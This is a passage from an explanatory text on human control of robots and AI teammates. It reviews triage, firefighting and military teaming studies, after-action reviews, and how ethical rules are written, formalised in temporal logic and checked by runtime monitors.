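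Handover is an attractive compromise because it seems to require less of the machine. A machine can detect that two patients need the last intensive-care bed without being able to decide who should get it. But handover only works if the designers have defined "morally sensitive" well, and the triage study illustrates how hard that is.

### The triage study

In November 2020, seven Dutch health professionals each played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. Three worked in hospitals, and four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. The participants sent patients to intensive care, to a general ward or home. The screen showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and marital status. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

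Every participant handled 16 patients alone, then another 16 with each of the three patterns, in the order shown in the table. A technical fault kept one participant from trying handover. The machine partner was a simple computer program, not a physical robot. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, gave them questionnaires, and then interviewed them about control and the program's explanations.

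For handover and supervised autonomy, the program gave each patient a score:

*Score* = 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average or 1 for mild, plus or minus 0.25 for each of four personal characteristics

A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward. Participants had stated beforehand whether they wanted to give anyone priority based on age, profession, gender or family situation.

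Suppose a participant had favoured people under 60, medical workers, women and parents. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care. A childless 70-year-old male accountant with severe symptoms would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ward. Most people would call this a moral decision, and many would think it a bad one. But the handover program passed patients to the participant only if their scores were equal and one bed was left. It would have decided both cases itself unless the participant noticed and took the patients back.

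Many participants changed their decision when the advice program disagreed with them, because they assumed its advice represented what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. In fact, the researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. A team's machine should therefore display where its advice comes from, and the recorder should store both the advice and the person's choice, so that a reviewer can see how often people deferred to the advice.

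### Control, time pressure and explanations

Participants felt most in control when they received only advice, and all seven felt strongly responsible for the patients in that condition. With handover, most found it hard to keep an overview because they could no longer use beds that the program had given away. They liked being able to take patients back, though, and one deliberately left patients with the program so that those patients would get care sooner.

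All seven participants were uncomfortable with supervised autonomy, and six liked this pattern least. They couldn't overrule the program and did not feel responsible for its decisions. They had set its values only minutes earlier, but none of them felt this was a form of control.

The program could explain its confidence level, which facts had influenced its output, or why it had ranked one option above another. Participants said afterwards that these explanations were useful, but they seldom read them during the task. One pointed out that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. The explanations were meant to keep people from trusting the program too much, but people who already trusted it saw no reason to read them.

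Seven participants are too few to show how health professionals in general would react. The patterns are also hard to compare because their order was fixed, with supervised autonomy always last, after rounds in which participants had made some or all of the decisions themselves. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants preferred advice, ranging from three to all seven.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, run in February 2021 with 21 people from outside medicine. They first did a round alone, then tried the three patterns in random order instead of a fixed one. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

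Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the program divided the patients, and next highest with advice. The program working alone did about as well as a person working alone. But participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the patterns. With so few people, the questionnaire may have missed a real difference, but the result is still a warning against relying on what operators report, because someone can feel in control of a team that is breaking its guidelines.

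Compliance with the guidelines isn't a perfect measure. Some participants deliberately broke them by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, to save an intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition. This helped them follow the guidelines more often across the whole group of patients. A reviewer who saw only that decision would record a violation, so the log needs a place for the person's reason.

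The experiment also casts doubt on setting a machine's values by questionnaire. Van den Bosch and colleagues scored each decision from −1 (against the participant's stated values) to +1 (in line with them). The average was close to zero in every round, including the one in which participants decided alone. One explanation is that people don't act on the values they report. But the program also averaged −0.14 when working alone, even though the researchers had built the stated values into it, so the measure may have been too crude. Until it is clear which explanation is right, a questionnaire is a poor basis for letting a robot make moral decisions.

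### What happens when the machine describes the consequences

People may ignore explanations because the content is wrong for the purpose. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman tested this in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) with 72 people in a simulated burning building. A software agent searched 14 offices for victims and repeatedly faced decisions such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate an injured person first, and whether to send firefighters in after someone with critical injuries.

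The agent estimated how morally sensitive each decision was and assigned it to itself or to the person, who could take decisions back from the agent. The researchers built the estimate with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and a survey in which 54 people rated situations on a seven-point scale. Moral sensitivity is a better basis for assigning a decision than a tie between two options' scores, since a situation can be highly sensitive even if one option scores higher.

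Each participant worked with two agents, one of which kept more decisions for itself. A third received no further information about why the agent had assigned a decision as it did. Another third saw which facts had contributed most, and the rest saw the possible consequences.

People trusted the less autonomous agent more on moral matters, agreed with it more and had more control over it. They also disagreed with the agents and took decisions back from them more often when they saw the possible consequences, especially in the most sensitive situations. This makes sense because "the firefighters may not get out" shows what is at stake, whereas "temperature contributed 40% to this decision" prompts a person to check the agent's calculation.

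Builders should still be careful with this result. The participants were mostly young university graduates rather than firefighters. More interventions are an improvement only if people step in where the agent is wrong, and a frightening description of the consequences could also lead someone to take over a decision the agent would have made better.

### Three soldiers and five robots

The Dutch military study looked at what soldiers themselves would want. Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote a scenario in which an explosion hits a block of flats in an invented country. One team searches for victims, while another secretly gathers information about possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with the abilities the researchers expected such machines to have in about eight years.

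The researchers chose five contexts that put different demands on the soldiers' control:

- the robot works where a soldier can see it;
- it works out of sight;
- it searches a house partly by itself;
- it helps to decide which victims need care first;
- it loses its network connection.

Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and came back a week later for a workshop on the values involved. They said that not knowing what an unseen robot was doing reduced their sense of control. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot they met was their own or an enemy's.

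The moral conflicts they discussed were mostly familiar from military work. Searching homes may protect the public but invades the residents' privacy. Protecting civilians may put soldiers at risk. Speed conflicts with care, and one soldier would always have put care first. They wanted the robots to assist while people remained responsible, particularly in triage, where they considered human perception essential. Their reasons were partly practical, since a robot with its camera 70 cm above the floor can miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

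However, several soldiers did not want control to mean approving a long series of robot actions. A rough calculation with invented figures shows the problem. If each of the five robots asks for one decision a minute, and each decision takes 20 seconds, the decisions take 100 seconds of human attention every minute. That is too much for one soldier, and three soldiers sharing the work would each spend more than half their time answering robots in a building that might contain a second bomb.

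Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making decisions before the mission, which they call prior control. For example, a commander can forbid a surveillance drone from flying low over civilians, instead of waiting for the drone to encounter them and request a decision. People then have time to think, and the drone can follow the instruction without a connection, but people have to decide without knowing the situation. Real-time control has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so van Diggelen and colleagues would normally combine the two.

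The triage study suggests that prior control will be unpopular, since its participants felt they had no control over values they had set in advance. Perhaps a concrete prohibition would feel different from a questionnaire about age and gender, because a soldier can see whether the drone follows it. Neither study tested this. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier review of 76 experiments on teams of people and autonomous machines. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, so there is little evidence from real missions.

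### When the operator gets the blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, discusses who should be held responsible if an AI triage tool wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. The nearest person often gets the blame and becomes the *moral crumple zone* mentioned earlier. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

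Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver was formally in charge when the car crashed, but had neither the time to react nor a clear idea of what was going on. A robot team that hands over every difficult decision can put its operator in the same position, and the handover pattern makes this more likely if the designers treat a message on a screen as a transfer of responsibility.

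To judge whether an operator could have intervened, investigators need evidence about three conditions.

| Condition | Entries to store | Evidence that intervention was unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the alert appeared, when the operator responded, how many other alerts were waiting, and the robot's speed and distance from the person at risk | The last chance to act passed before anyone could have read the alert and responded |
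| Information | What was on the screen, how old the video was, and what the robot had detected but not sent | The screen lacked the fact that made the situation dangerous |
| Authority | The operator's permissions, the orders in force, the controls available in that mode, and the robot's response to each command | The software or a superior would have blocked the command |

The recorder can't directly store the latest time the operator could have acted, but investigators can calculate it. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a person 6 metres away and needs 1 metre to stop. It must receive the command within 5 seconds. If the alert and the command each take half a second to arrive, the operator has 4 seconds to read, decide and press the button. That may be enough for someone watching only this robot, but it isn't enough for someone who is also answering two other alerts.

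If an operator had the time, information and authority to act but did nothing, the record may count against them, and it should. If the operator lacked any one of these, that suggests other people bear responsibility. Ethicists use the term *problem of many hands* for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the use of military force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. A care home has fewer stages, but someone chose the robot, someone set the alert threshold and someone decided that one nurse would supervise five machines at night. The record should also include their names and decisions.

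### Reflecting together on what to change

A team can divide responsibility fairly and still not know what to do differently. To work that out, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, propose a method in which people and a machine review moral decisions together. They base it on *wide reflective equilibrium*, a way of reasoning that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls.

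Someone who uses wide reflective equilibrium compares judgements about particular cases, general moral principles, and background theories about how people and the world work. If these conflict, any of them may change. For example, a nurse may believe that a robot should always respect a patient's wishes, and also that a robot was right to call a doctor for a confused man who had told it not to. She could drop the judgement about this case, limit the principle to patients who understand their situation, or find out more about confusion. She keeps making revisions until her judgements, principles and theories fit together. People who use the method have to make their reasons explicit, but it doesn't calculate an answer for them.

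Jonker and colleagues combine this with a control loop from computer science that has four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers designed the loop so that computer systems could manage themselves, but in the new version people take part in every step.

| Step | What the machine contributes | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects data and calculates measures linked to a value, such as fairness | Report what the machine can't observe |
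| Analyse | Explains its behaviour and answers questions | Explain their concerns and interpret the evidence |
| Plan | Helps to work out possible changes | Decide what changes, who is responsible for it and whether to bring in an outside expert |
| Execute | Applies the change and monitors its effects | Check that the change works, and reopen the question if it doesn't |

Either the people or the machine can start a review by reporting that something violated an agreed value or differed from what they expected. Both must also check the agreed measures regularly, because they would otherwise miss slow changes. The review may change the machine's behaviour, the division of work, the principles or the people's judgements, but people make the final decision. The system logs each change, and any decision that the team needs no outside expert, along with the reasons.

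Jonker and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical program that helps someone negotiate fairly. The user is better off than the other party and wants to offer him more because he needs it. The program detects that he has rejected an offer that clearly favoured him and reports this to the user, who has to talk to him to find out that she has hurt his pride. She then adds to her offer a job that he could do for her, so that he gets more without receiving charity.

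A well-known objection to reflective equilibrium is that a group can make its beliefs consistent without making them right. If every member of a rescue team thinks that colleagues should be saved before strangers, their judgements and principles will fit together. The machine won't necessarily help, since it may have learned its values from the same people. The best protection is to include someone who represents those outside the team. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that ethicists and representatives of civilians take part in the analysis of moral risks before a mission, and it makes just as much sense to include them in the review afterwards.

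### A constructed example

Jonker and colleagues' method covers how to reason but not how to run a meeting. Armies and emergency services use the *after-action review*, in which a team discusses what it planned, what happened, why, and what to change. The following example combines the method with this format. Its people, events and numbers are invented.

Ruth commands a rescue team searching a block of flats after a gas explosion. Daniel operates two robots, and Amina is the medic. Before the mission, they agree that the robots will hand over any choice between casualties to a human. Robot 2 then finds two people and goes to one of them without asking.

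| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 10:12:05 | Robot 1 loses its video connection; Daniel starts to restore it |
| 10:12:20 | Robot 2 finds a man under a door; estimated injury: mild |
| 10:12:31 | Robot 2 hears a woman calling; estimated injury: average |
| 10:12:33 | Robot 2 classifies the choice as routine and selects the woman; a message appears on Daniel's screen for 4 seconds |
| 10:12:41 | Robot 2 leaves the man |
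| 10:13:50 | Daniel restores Robot 1's connection |
| 10:26:41 | Amina reaches the man |

The woman is safe. The man survives, but the 14-minute delay leaves him with permanent injuries. Amina starts the review because his condition was plainly not "mild".

The team planned for the robots to hand over any choice between casualties to the humans. Nobody in the team knew that the software, much like the program in the triage study, handed over a choice only if the two estimates were equal.

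*What happened?* The team goes through the log and adds what is missing. Amina reports that the man was pale and barely breathing, which the robot had no sensor to detect. Daniel had the authority to stop Robot 2 but lacked the time and information to do so. He says he never saw the message, which was visible for only 4 of the 8 seconds he had to intervene. During those 8 seconds he was repairing the connection to the other robot.

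The error happened because the robot based its estimates largely on sound and movement, so it scored someone who shouted higher than someone too badly hurt to make a noise. The handover rule was too narrow to bring this error to a person's attention.

The obvious change is to correct the estimates so that silence counts as a danger sign. The reflective method helps here because the team has to compare its judgement about the man with its principles. Ruth's principle is that the most seriously injured person comes first, so the robot should have stayed with him. Amina disagrees because smoke was spreading towards the woman, who might have died if nobody had come. Amina's judgement doesn't fit Ruth's principle, so they replace the principle with one that gives help first to the person who will lose most by waiting.

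That principle fits both judgements, but the background facts make it hard for the robot to apply. It can't measure breathing through a door or predict where the smoke will go, so the team decides that correcting the estimates isn't enough. The robot must now hand over whenever it knows of two casualties and can't reach both within two minutes, even if their scores differ. If nobody answers within 15 seconds, it stays with the casualty it is already with, marks the other's position and sounds an alarm.

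The machine applies the proposed rule to the logs of 50 earlier exercises. The old rule produced 4 handovers, while the new one would have produced 31, with no more than two in the same minute. Daniel thinks he can manage that if the alert also goes to Ruth and stays on the screen until he answers it.

Ruth approves the change. The log stores the old and new rules, the reasons, Amina's remaining doubt about the 15 seconds, and the name of the engineer who will make the change. The team also agrees to review the rule again if more than one handover in ten goes unanswered during the next ten missions.

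Without the log, the team might well have told Daniel to watch his screen more carefully. An automatic restriction after the harm, like the one in Arkin's adaptor, might have slowed the robot down, but neither response would have changed the rule that kept the decision from reaching a person.

### Trust after a mistake

After a mistake, a team also has to decide how much to trust the robot. Researchers who study *trust repair* usually ask how a machine can regain trust, for example by apologising or explaining. But people can also trust a machine too much after it has done wrong. Van den Bosch and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate that had recommended something unethical, even though they disagreed with the recommendation. The experimenters suspected *automation bias*, the tendency to favour advice from automated systems and disregard evidence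 against it.

*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, found something similar in triage. Participants received advice from either a biased or an unbiased program, without explanations. Those with the biased program did not notice its mistakes or correct for its bias. A team like this needs a review that lowers its trust in the robot, and a skilful apology from the robot could make matters worse.

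It helps to treat trust as something like a contract, in which a person trusts a machine to do a particular thing in particular circumstances. Van den Bosch and colleagues take this idea from other research on trust in AI. In the constructed example, Amina has good reason not to trust the robot's estimates of injury. She can still come to trust it to hand over choices between casualties, and she can check whether it does in the log of the next ten missions. The soldiers in the Dutch study expected trust to grow slowly as robots improved and people trained with them. They also said that trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback", meaning that it is lost faster than it is gained.

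The experiments by Verhagen and colleagues and by van den Bosch and colleagues measured how people worked with a machine, but not how they worked with it after reviewing a mistake together. To find out whether reviews improve trust, researchers could stage the same robot error for many teams, then secretly correct the fault for half of them. In each half, some teams would review the error using the log, some would hear an apology from the robot, and the rest would carry on without either. If the reviews work, teams that held one should rely on the robot more when its fault has been corrected than when it has not.

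### Hindsight, deference, rank and fear

*Hindsight bias* can distort a review even if the log is complete. It makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. After the man's injuries, the message on Daniel's screen looks like a clear warning, but at 10:12:33 it was one line of text that called the decision routine. To counter this bias, the team can ask an operator from another team, who doesn't know the outcome, to look at Daniel's screen as it was at that moment and say what she would have done. If she would also have carried on repairing the connection, the fault probably isn't Daniel's.

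People may also defer to the log. The entry "mild", recorded with an exact time, proves only that the software produced this estimate, but it may make Amina's memory of a pale man seem vague. The triage participants who gave up their own opinions to follow ten strangers' choices were experienced professionals, so expertise alone doesn't prevent such deference. The log should label each entry as a measurement, an estimate or a human report, and team members, like accident witnesses, should give their own accounts before they see the log.

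Rank has a similar effect. If Ruth opens the meeting by saying that Daniel should have been watching, Amina may keep her doubts about the robot to herself. It is better if the most junior member speaks first and someone other than the commander leads the discussion. Ruth still makes the final decision, but after hearing the others. The soldiers in the Dutch study connected responsibility with the chain of command, so a review that abolished rank altogether would probably fail in an army.

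Fear of blame is the hardest of these to remove, and the hybrid method may increase it. Jonker and colleagues want the system to log the reasoning behind every change, which could discourage people from speaking openly. The team could record the reasons for a decision and who approved it, but not who offered each reason. Any disciplinary inquiry should be separate from the team's review, as after an accident. Otherwise Daniel has good reason to claim that he always reads his messages, and the team won't find out that he stopped reading them weeks ago because there were too many.

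## Turning findings into ethical requirements that can be tested

Ruth has approved the wording of the rescue team's new handover rule. Before the rule can change what a robot does, an engineer has to decide when a robot "knows of" a casualty, how it should estimate two minutes of travel, and how to check later whether the rule worked. These decisions are part of machine ethics engineering, the work of specifying, building, verifying and maintaining ethical behaviour in machines.

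People reviewing the log from a robot's recorder might find that no engineer learned of a lost connection. Developers turn this finding into a requirement that an engineer must learn of any lost connection, and then write the requirement as a rule precise enough for software. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the running robot against this rule and reports or blocks violations. New records then show whether the problem has stopped.

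### Looking for harm before it happens

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, sets out a way to look for possible harms during design, so that developers don't have to wait for an accident to get their requirements. Winfield and colleagues describe the 2016 edition, which lists 20 ethical hazards and risks under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a robot that deceives its user, and a risk is the harm that could result. The guide suggests measures to reduce each risk and ways to check that the measures work.

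Winfield and colleagues call ethical risk assessment the "opposite face" of accident investigation. An assessor starts with a hazard and looks for the injuries it could cause, rather than tracing an injury back to its causes. In Rose's case, an assessor could have found that every alarm depended on the home hub by asking what would happen if it failed.

The two activities should share one list of hazards. If an accident involves a hazard that was already on the list, either the protection against it failed or nobody built any. If the hazard is missing, the developers should add it and check their other robots for it.

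### Asking people what the robot should do

Risk assessment can identify deception as a hazard without settling whether a robot may ever deceive someone. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts about two cases. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills and might give up unless encouraged by deception. In the other, a child is losing at the board game Connect Four, and the other player could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. Lay people gave their own opinions, while the experts applied five ethical theories and could also answer "uncertain".

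Lay people were significantly less willing to accept deception about the pills than in the game when the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. The experts' answers showed the same difference under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics, but the difference was not significant under social justice theory. A developer could derive from this the requirement that the robot must not tell people they have sorted their pills correctly when they haven't, however frustrated they are.

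The results were less clear when the adult and the child had each made only one mistake. The difference was significant under the ethics of care (p = 0.031) but not under Kantian ethics (p = 0.063) or among lay people (p = 0.055). The two theories disagree less than this suggests, because their results differ by only one expert's answer. An exact test gives 0.031 if six experts judge the two cases differently, all in the same direction, and 0.063 if five do.

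The "uncertain" answers are more informative. They made up 22% of the experts' answers about the pills and 38% of those about the game. Chen and colleagues excluded them from the tests, but a developer should keep them because they show which decisions the robot should leave to someone else, such as the child's parents.

The survey doesn't directly compare lay people with experts, since each test compares the two cases within one group or theory. The p-values also don't measure how many people accepted deception, so most respondents could have rejected it in both cases. Before adopting the requirement, the developer should also ask people who need help with their pills.

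### Combining duties and consequences

In Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, the proposal is an ethical controller for machines such as driverless trains and automated factories. It combines fixed duties with predictions of consequences, and its method depends on the situation:

- In a normal situation, the ordinary controls operate within safety limits.
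- In a known situation with an ethical risk, the controller applies fixed rules. If these leave several options or none, it simulates the possible actions and chooses the least harmful.
- In an unknown situation, it simulates a set of default actions and chooses the best.

Suppose a fire breaks out on a train in a tunnel. A duty to make an emergency stop doesn't determine where to stop, so the controller simulates three options for the 90 passengers.

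| Where the train stops | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, in the tunnel | 63 | 27 |
| At the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |

In a second simulation, two fires start at once in a factory whose designers had planned for only one. If the system just sounds the alarm and opens all the doors, 9 of the 37 workers die. The controller instead sends everyone to the west exit, because this reduces the deaths to 5.

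Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking these numbers literally. Their model of fire is very simple, and all the workers in their simulation follow the controller's advice. They also give only one result per option, so the difference between 84 and 83 survivors may be due to chance.

The factory simulation also shows how dangerous bad advice can be. Sending everyone to the east exit kills 25 workers, far more than die when the ordinary alarm is used. The controller might choose that exit if a faulty sensor reported a fire in the wrong place. When the sensor data are doubtful, the ordinary alarm is probably the better default.

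The controller logs its decision whenever it relies on predicted consequences. Designers can later approve or correct the decision and add the situation to the list of known situations for every machine in the fleet. After the factory fire, for example, the next update could contain a rule for two simultaneous fires. This is a good way to turn records into requirements, but the simulations end with the controller's choice and don't test an update.

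### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

Ethical rules usually need exceptions. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, state these exceptions explicitly. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot whose user tells it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A further exception makes it open them anyway if the user is highly distressed.

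Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Write the rules with users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and regulators.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the robot follows them.

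If the developers can't complete a stage, they should cancel the robot. The principles behind the rules come from laws, ethical theories and standards, including the 2023 edition of BS 8611.

Their example is a home robot with these two rules, among others:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person doesn't agree to it, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

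Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. One rule now requires the robot to call within two minutes, while another forbids it from calling for the next three minutes. A program detects this conflict by comparing the rules in pairs, including their timing. Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute.

This makes the rules consistent, but it weakens the man's refusal, because the robot may now call against his wishes after one minute instead of four. The robot might still have to wait almost a minute before reporting a fire. An exception for smoke alarms would solve both problems.

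A different program checks whether the rules, taken together, prevent the robot from doing its job. It found that the robot would treat an unconscious person's silence as a refusal, since that person can't agree to anything. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

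The last stage checks the robot's design. In one faulty design, the robot kept fetching ingredients for a meal after someone had fallen. The verification software produced a sequence of events in which the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four, so the engineers could see what to correct.

Even the word "unless" can cause trouble. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One says, in shortened form:

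*When the patient stops exercising, show the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them, unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask what they want, unless the exercise has caused a physical problem, in which case stop and alert a nurse.*

In De Sanctis and colleagues' system, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply too, so a patient who finishes every repetition but hurts her knee will still see the next exercise. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and want other software to handle severe problems. In the rule language Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost exception that applies decides, so the same rule would stop the session. Developers should agree on the expected result for cases like the injured knee before anyone translates a rule into code.

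### One rule from start to finish

The recommendation in Rose's case to tell a maintenance engineer about a lost connection suggests a rule: *if the robot loses its connection, alert a maintainer within 60 seconds unless a person needs urgent help*. The 60-second limit and the other times in this example are illustrative. A real limit should depend on how long the resident can safely go without a working alarm.

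The developers first have to define the terms so that software can evaluate them:

- *lost*: the moment when the robot has received no reply from the hub for 5 seconds;
- *urgent*: the fall detector, the alarm bracelet or the speech recogniser reports an emergency;
- *alert*: the maintainer's phone confirms that it has received the message.

They can then write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

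G(*lost* ∧ ¬*urgent* → F≤60 *alert*)

G means "at every moment", and F≤60 means "at some moment in the next 60 seconds". The other symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

The formula reveals a gap in the original sentence. If someone needs urgent help, the rule requires nothing, so the robot could ignore both the emergency and the broken connection. A second formula closes the gap:

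G(*lost* ∧ *urgent* → F≤10 (*call* ∧ F≤60 *alert*))

The robot must now call for help within 10 seconds and alert the maintainer within 60 seconds of the call.

Reconnecting doesn't cancel the duty to send an alert. If it did, a robot with an intermittent connection, like Rose's, could be offline for 50 seconds of every minute without ever having to send one.

To check the two formulas, the monitor needs these fields from the log:

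| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time of the hub's last reply | Determines when the connection was lost |
| Urgency estimate and the sensor readings behind it | Determines which formula applies |
| Time of the alert, connection used, and time of the phone's confirmation | Tests the 60-second limit |
| Time of any emergency call | Tests the 10-second limit |
| Seconds since the robot started | Measures intervals correctly even if the robot resets its clock on reconnecting |
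| Version of the rule | Lets investigators apply the rule that was in force at the time |

A *trace* is the sequence of events that the monitor checks. Here are two for a robot whose user doesn't need urgent help:

| Seconds after loss | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connection lost | Connection lost |
| 2 | Robot sends alert over mobile network | Robot sends alert over home network |
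| 6 | Phone confirms alert | No entry |
| 60 | No entry | Monitor reports a missed deadline |
| 340 | No entry | Connection returns and phone confirms alert |

The second robot sent its alert promptly, but over the connection that had just failed. If the developers had defined *alert* as "the robot has sent a message", both traces would pass.

A trace also passes if the connection never fails, because the rule never applies. So a month without violations may mean only that the hub worked. Testers should switch off the hub, with and without a simulated fall, and check the result.

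Next, suppose the robot has a privacy mode in which it may send nothing outside the home without the resident's consent:

G(*private* ∧ ¬*consent* → ¬*send*)

If the connection fails while privacy mode is on, the robot must send an alert within 60 seconds. If the resident leaves privacy mode on and doesn't consent, the robot must not send one. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which one rule requires a message to a caregiver and another blocks it, and interprets it as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy.

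The privacy rule above is too broad because it would also stop the robot from calling an ambulance. The developers could limit the ban to information about the resident, exempt emergency calls, and restrict the alert to a serial number and a fault code. The maintenance company can still link the serial number to an address, so the resident should agree to these alerts when the robot is installed.

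Conflict-checking software can find this problem only if the developers specify that alerts and emergency calls both involve sending data. Otherwise, the software will treat *alert*, *call* and *send* as unrelated actions and find no conflict.

### Monitoring a running robot

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends a monitoring tool for robots that use ROS 2, a common software platform. The monitor intercepts messages between the robot's programs and converts them into text records. It can store these records or send them to a separate program, called an oracle, that checks them against the rules.

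The new version can monitor long tasks, such as driving to another room. Blocking messages isn't enough to stop such a task, because the robot will keep driving even if the monitor suppresses its progress reports. The monitor has to reject the task before it starts or send a command to cancel it.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Their rules allowed the robot to start driving only with its arm in a safe position, and prohibited it from starting an arm movement or opening its gripper while driving. Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm in one scenario and dropped a box in the other. With the monitor, it did neither and continued to its destination. The researchers didn't test whether the monitor would stop the robot from setting off with its arm in an unsafe position.

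These are safety rules, and their conditions are relatively easy to measure. A joint angle shows whether an arm is folded, but no sensor directly measures whether someone needs urgent help. The monitor would enforce an ethical rule the same way, but its output would be only as reliable as the robot's estimate of the person's condition.

Monitoring also takes time. In a benchmark with 7,600 combinations of settings, tasks took a median of 6.5 times as long with the monitor. The tasks were tiny calculations, so the ratio would be much lower for a longer task, such as a robot crossing a room. The median delay per task ranged from about 5 to 17 milliseconds, depending on how much data the task produced. The benchmark's oracle approved everything without evaluating a rule, and the tasks ran one at a time, so a working robot could have longer delays.

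De Sanctis and colleagues measured an average delay of 76 milliseconds for their monitoring system, SLEEC@run.time, with a maximum of 104. It ran mainly on a workstation that communicated with a small robot over WiFi. This delay hardly matters for a 60-second deadline, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels nearly 8 centimetres in 76 milliseconds. Collision avoidance should therefore not depend on this monitor. Designers who run a monitor on another computer also need to plan for it losing its connection to the robot.

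The ROSMonitoring extension can reject or cancel a task, which is enough to enforce a prohibition, but it can't make a robot send an alert that its software has failed to send. SLEEC@run.time, by contrast, can give the robot new tasks, and its rules can include a fallback for a missed deadline. In the rehabilitation centre, for example, the robot alerts a nurse if it can't wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes. The connection rule could have a fallback too, such as sounding an alarm in the corridor.

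A monitor that intervenes can't be part of the ethical black box, because the recorder must not affect the robot. The monitor belongs with the software that controls behaviour, like the ethical layer on Winfield's robots, and should send every verdict and intervention to the recorder. Otherwise, an investigator who sees that a robot stood still beside an injured person can't tell whether the monitor or the rest of the control software kept it there.

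### What the rules leave out, and who writes them

Some moral terms lose part of their meaning when developers turn them into measurements. A robot might define "highly distressed" as a loud voice and a fast pulse, but a frightened person may also go quiet. Measuring consequences poses a similar difficulty for the ethical controller. Counting deaths in a fire is straightforward, but Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge that more complex harms are hard to put into one score and that cultures may value them differently. It is also unclear how far into the future the controller should count consequences.

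Developers can add more exceptions, but they can't foresee every situation. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when a set of rules is sufficient. In situations the rules don't cover, the robot needs a cautious default behavior and a person it can contact.

The choice of rules also depends on who takes part. De Sanctis and colleagues discussed their rules in interviews with four experts, all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. The experts disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, but one considered it a legal requirement instead, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted that view. This changed only the principles listed beside the rule, but those principles could matter if the rule later conflicts with another.

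Patients and nurses would probably have raised different questions, such as whether a patient wants a robot to wake her for lunch. They should help write the rules, and the developers should record who proposed each one, who objected and who made the final decision. After an accident, investigators could then check whether anyone had predicted the problem.

Perfect compliance with a rule doesn't prove that the rule is right. SLEEC@run.time produced the expected response in all 750 test cases. But the researchers derived the expected responses from the same rules the software used, so the test shows that the software applied the rules correctly, not that patients were better off. If a rule wrongly required the robot to ignore a patient's sore knee, the robot would pass by ignoring it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into logic, likewise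 calls an ethical review of the whole system essential.

Developers can look for bad rules by comparing violations with harm.

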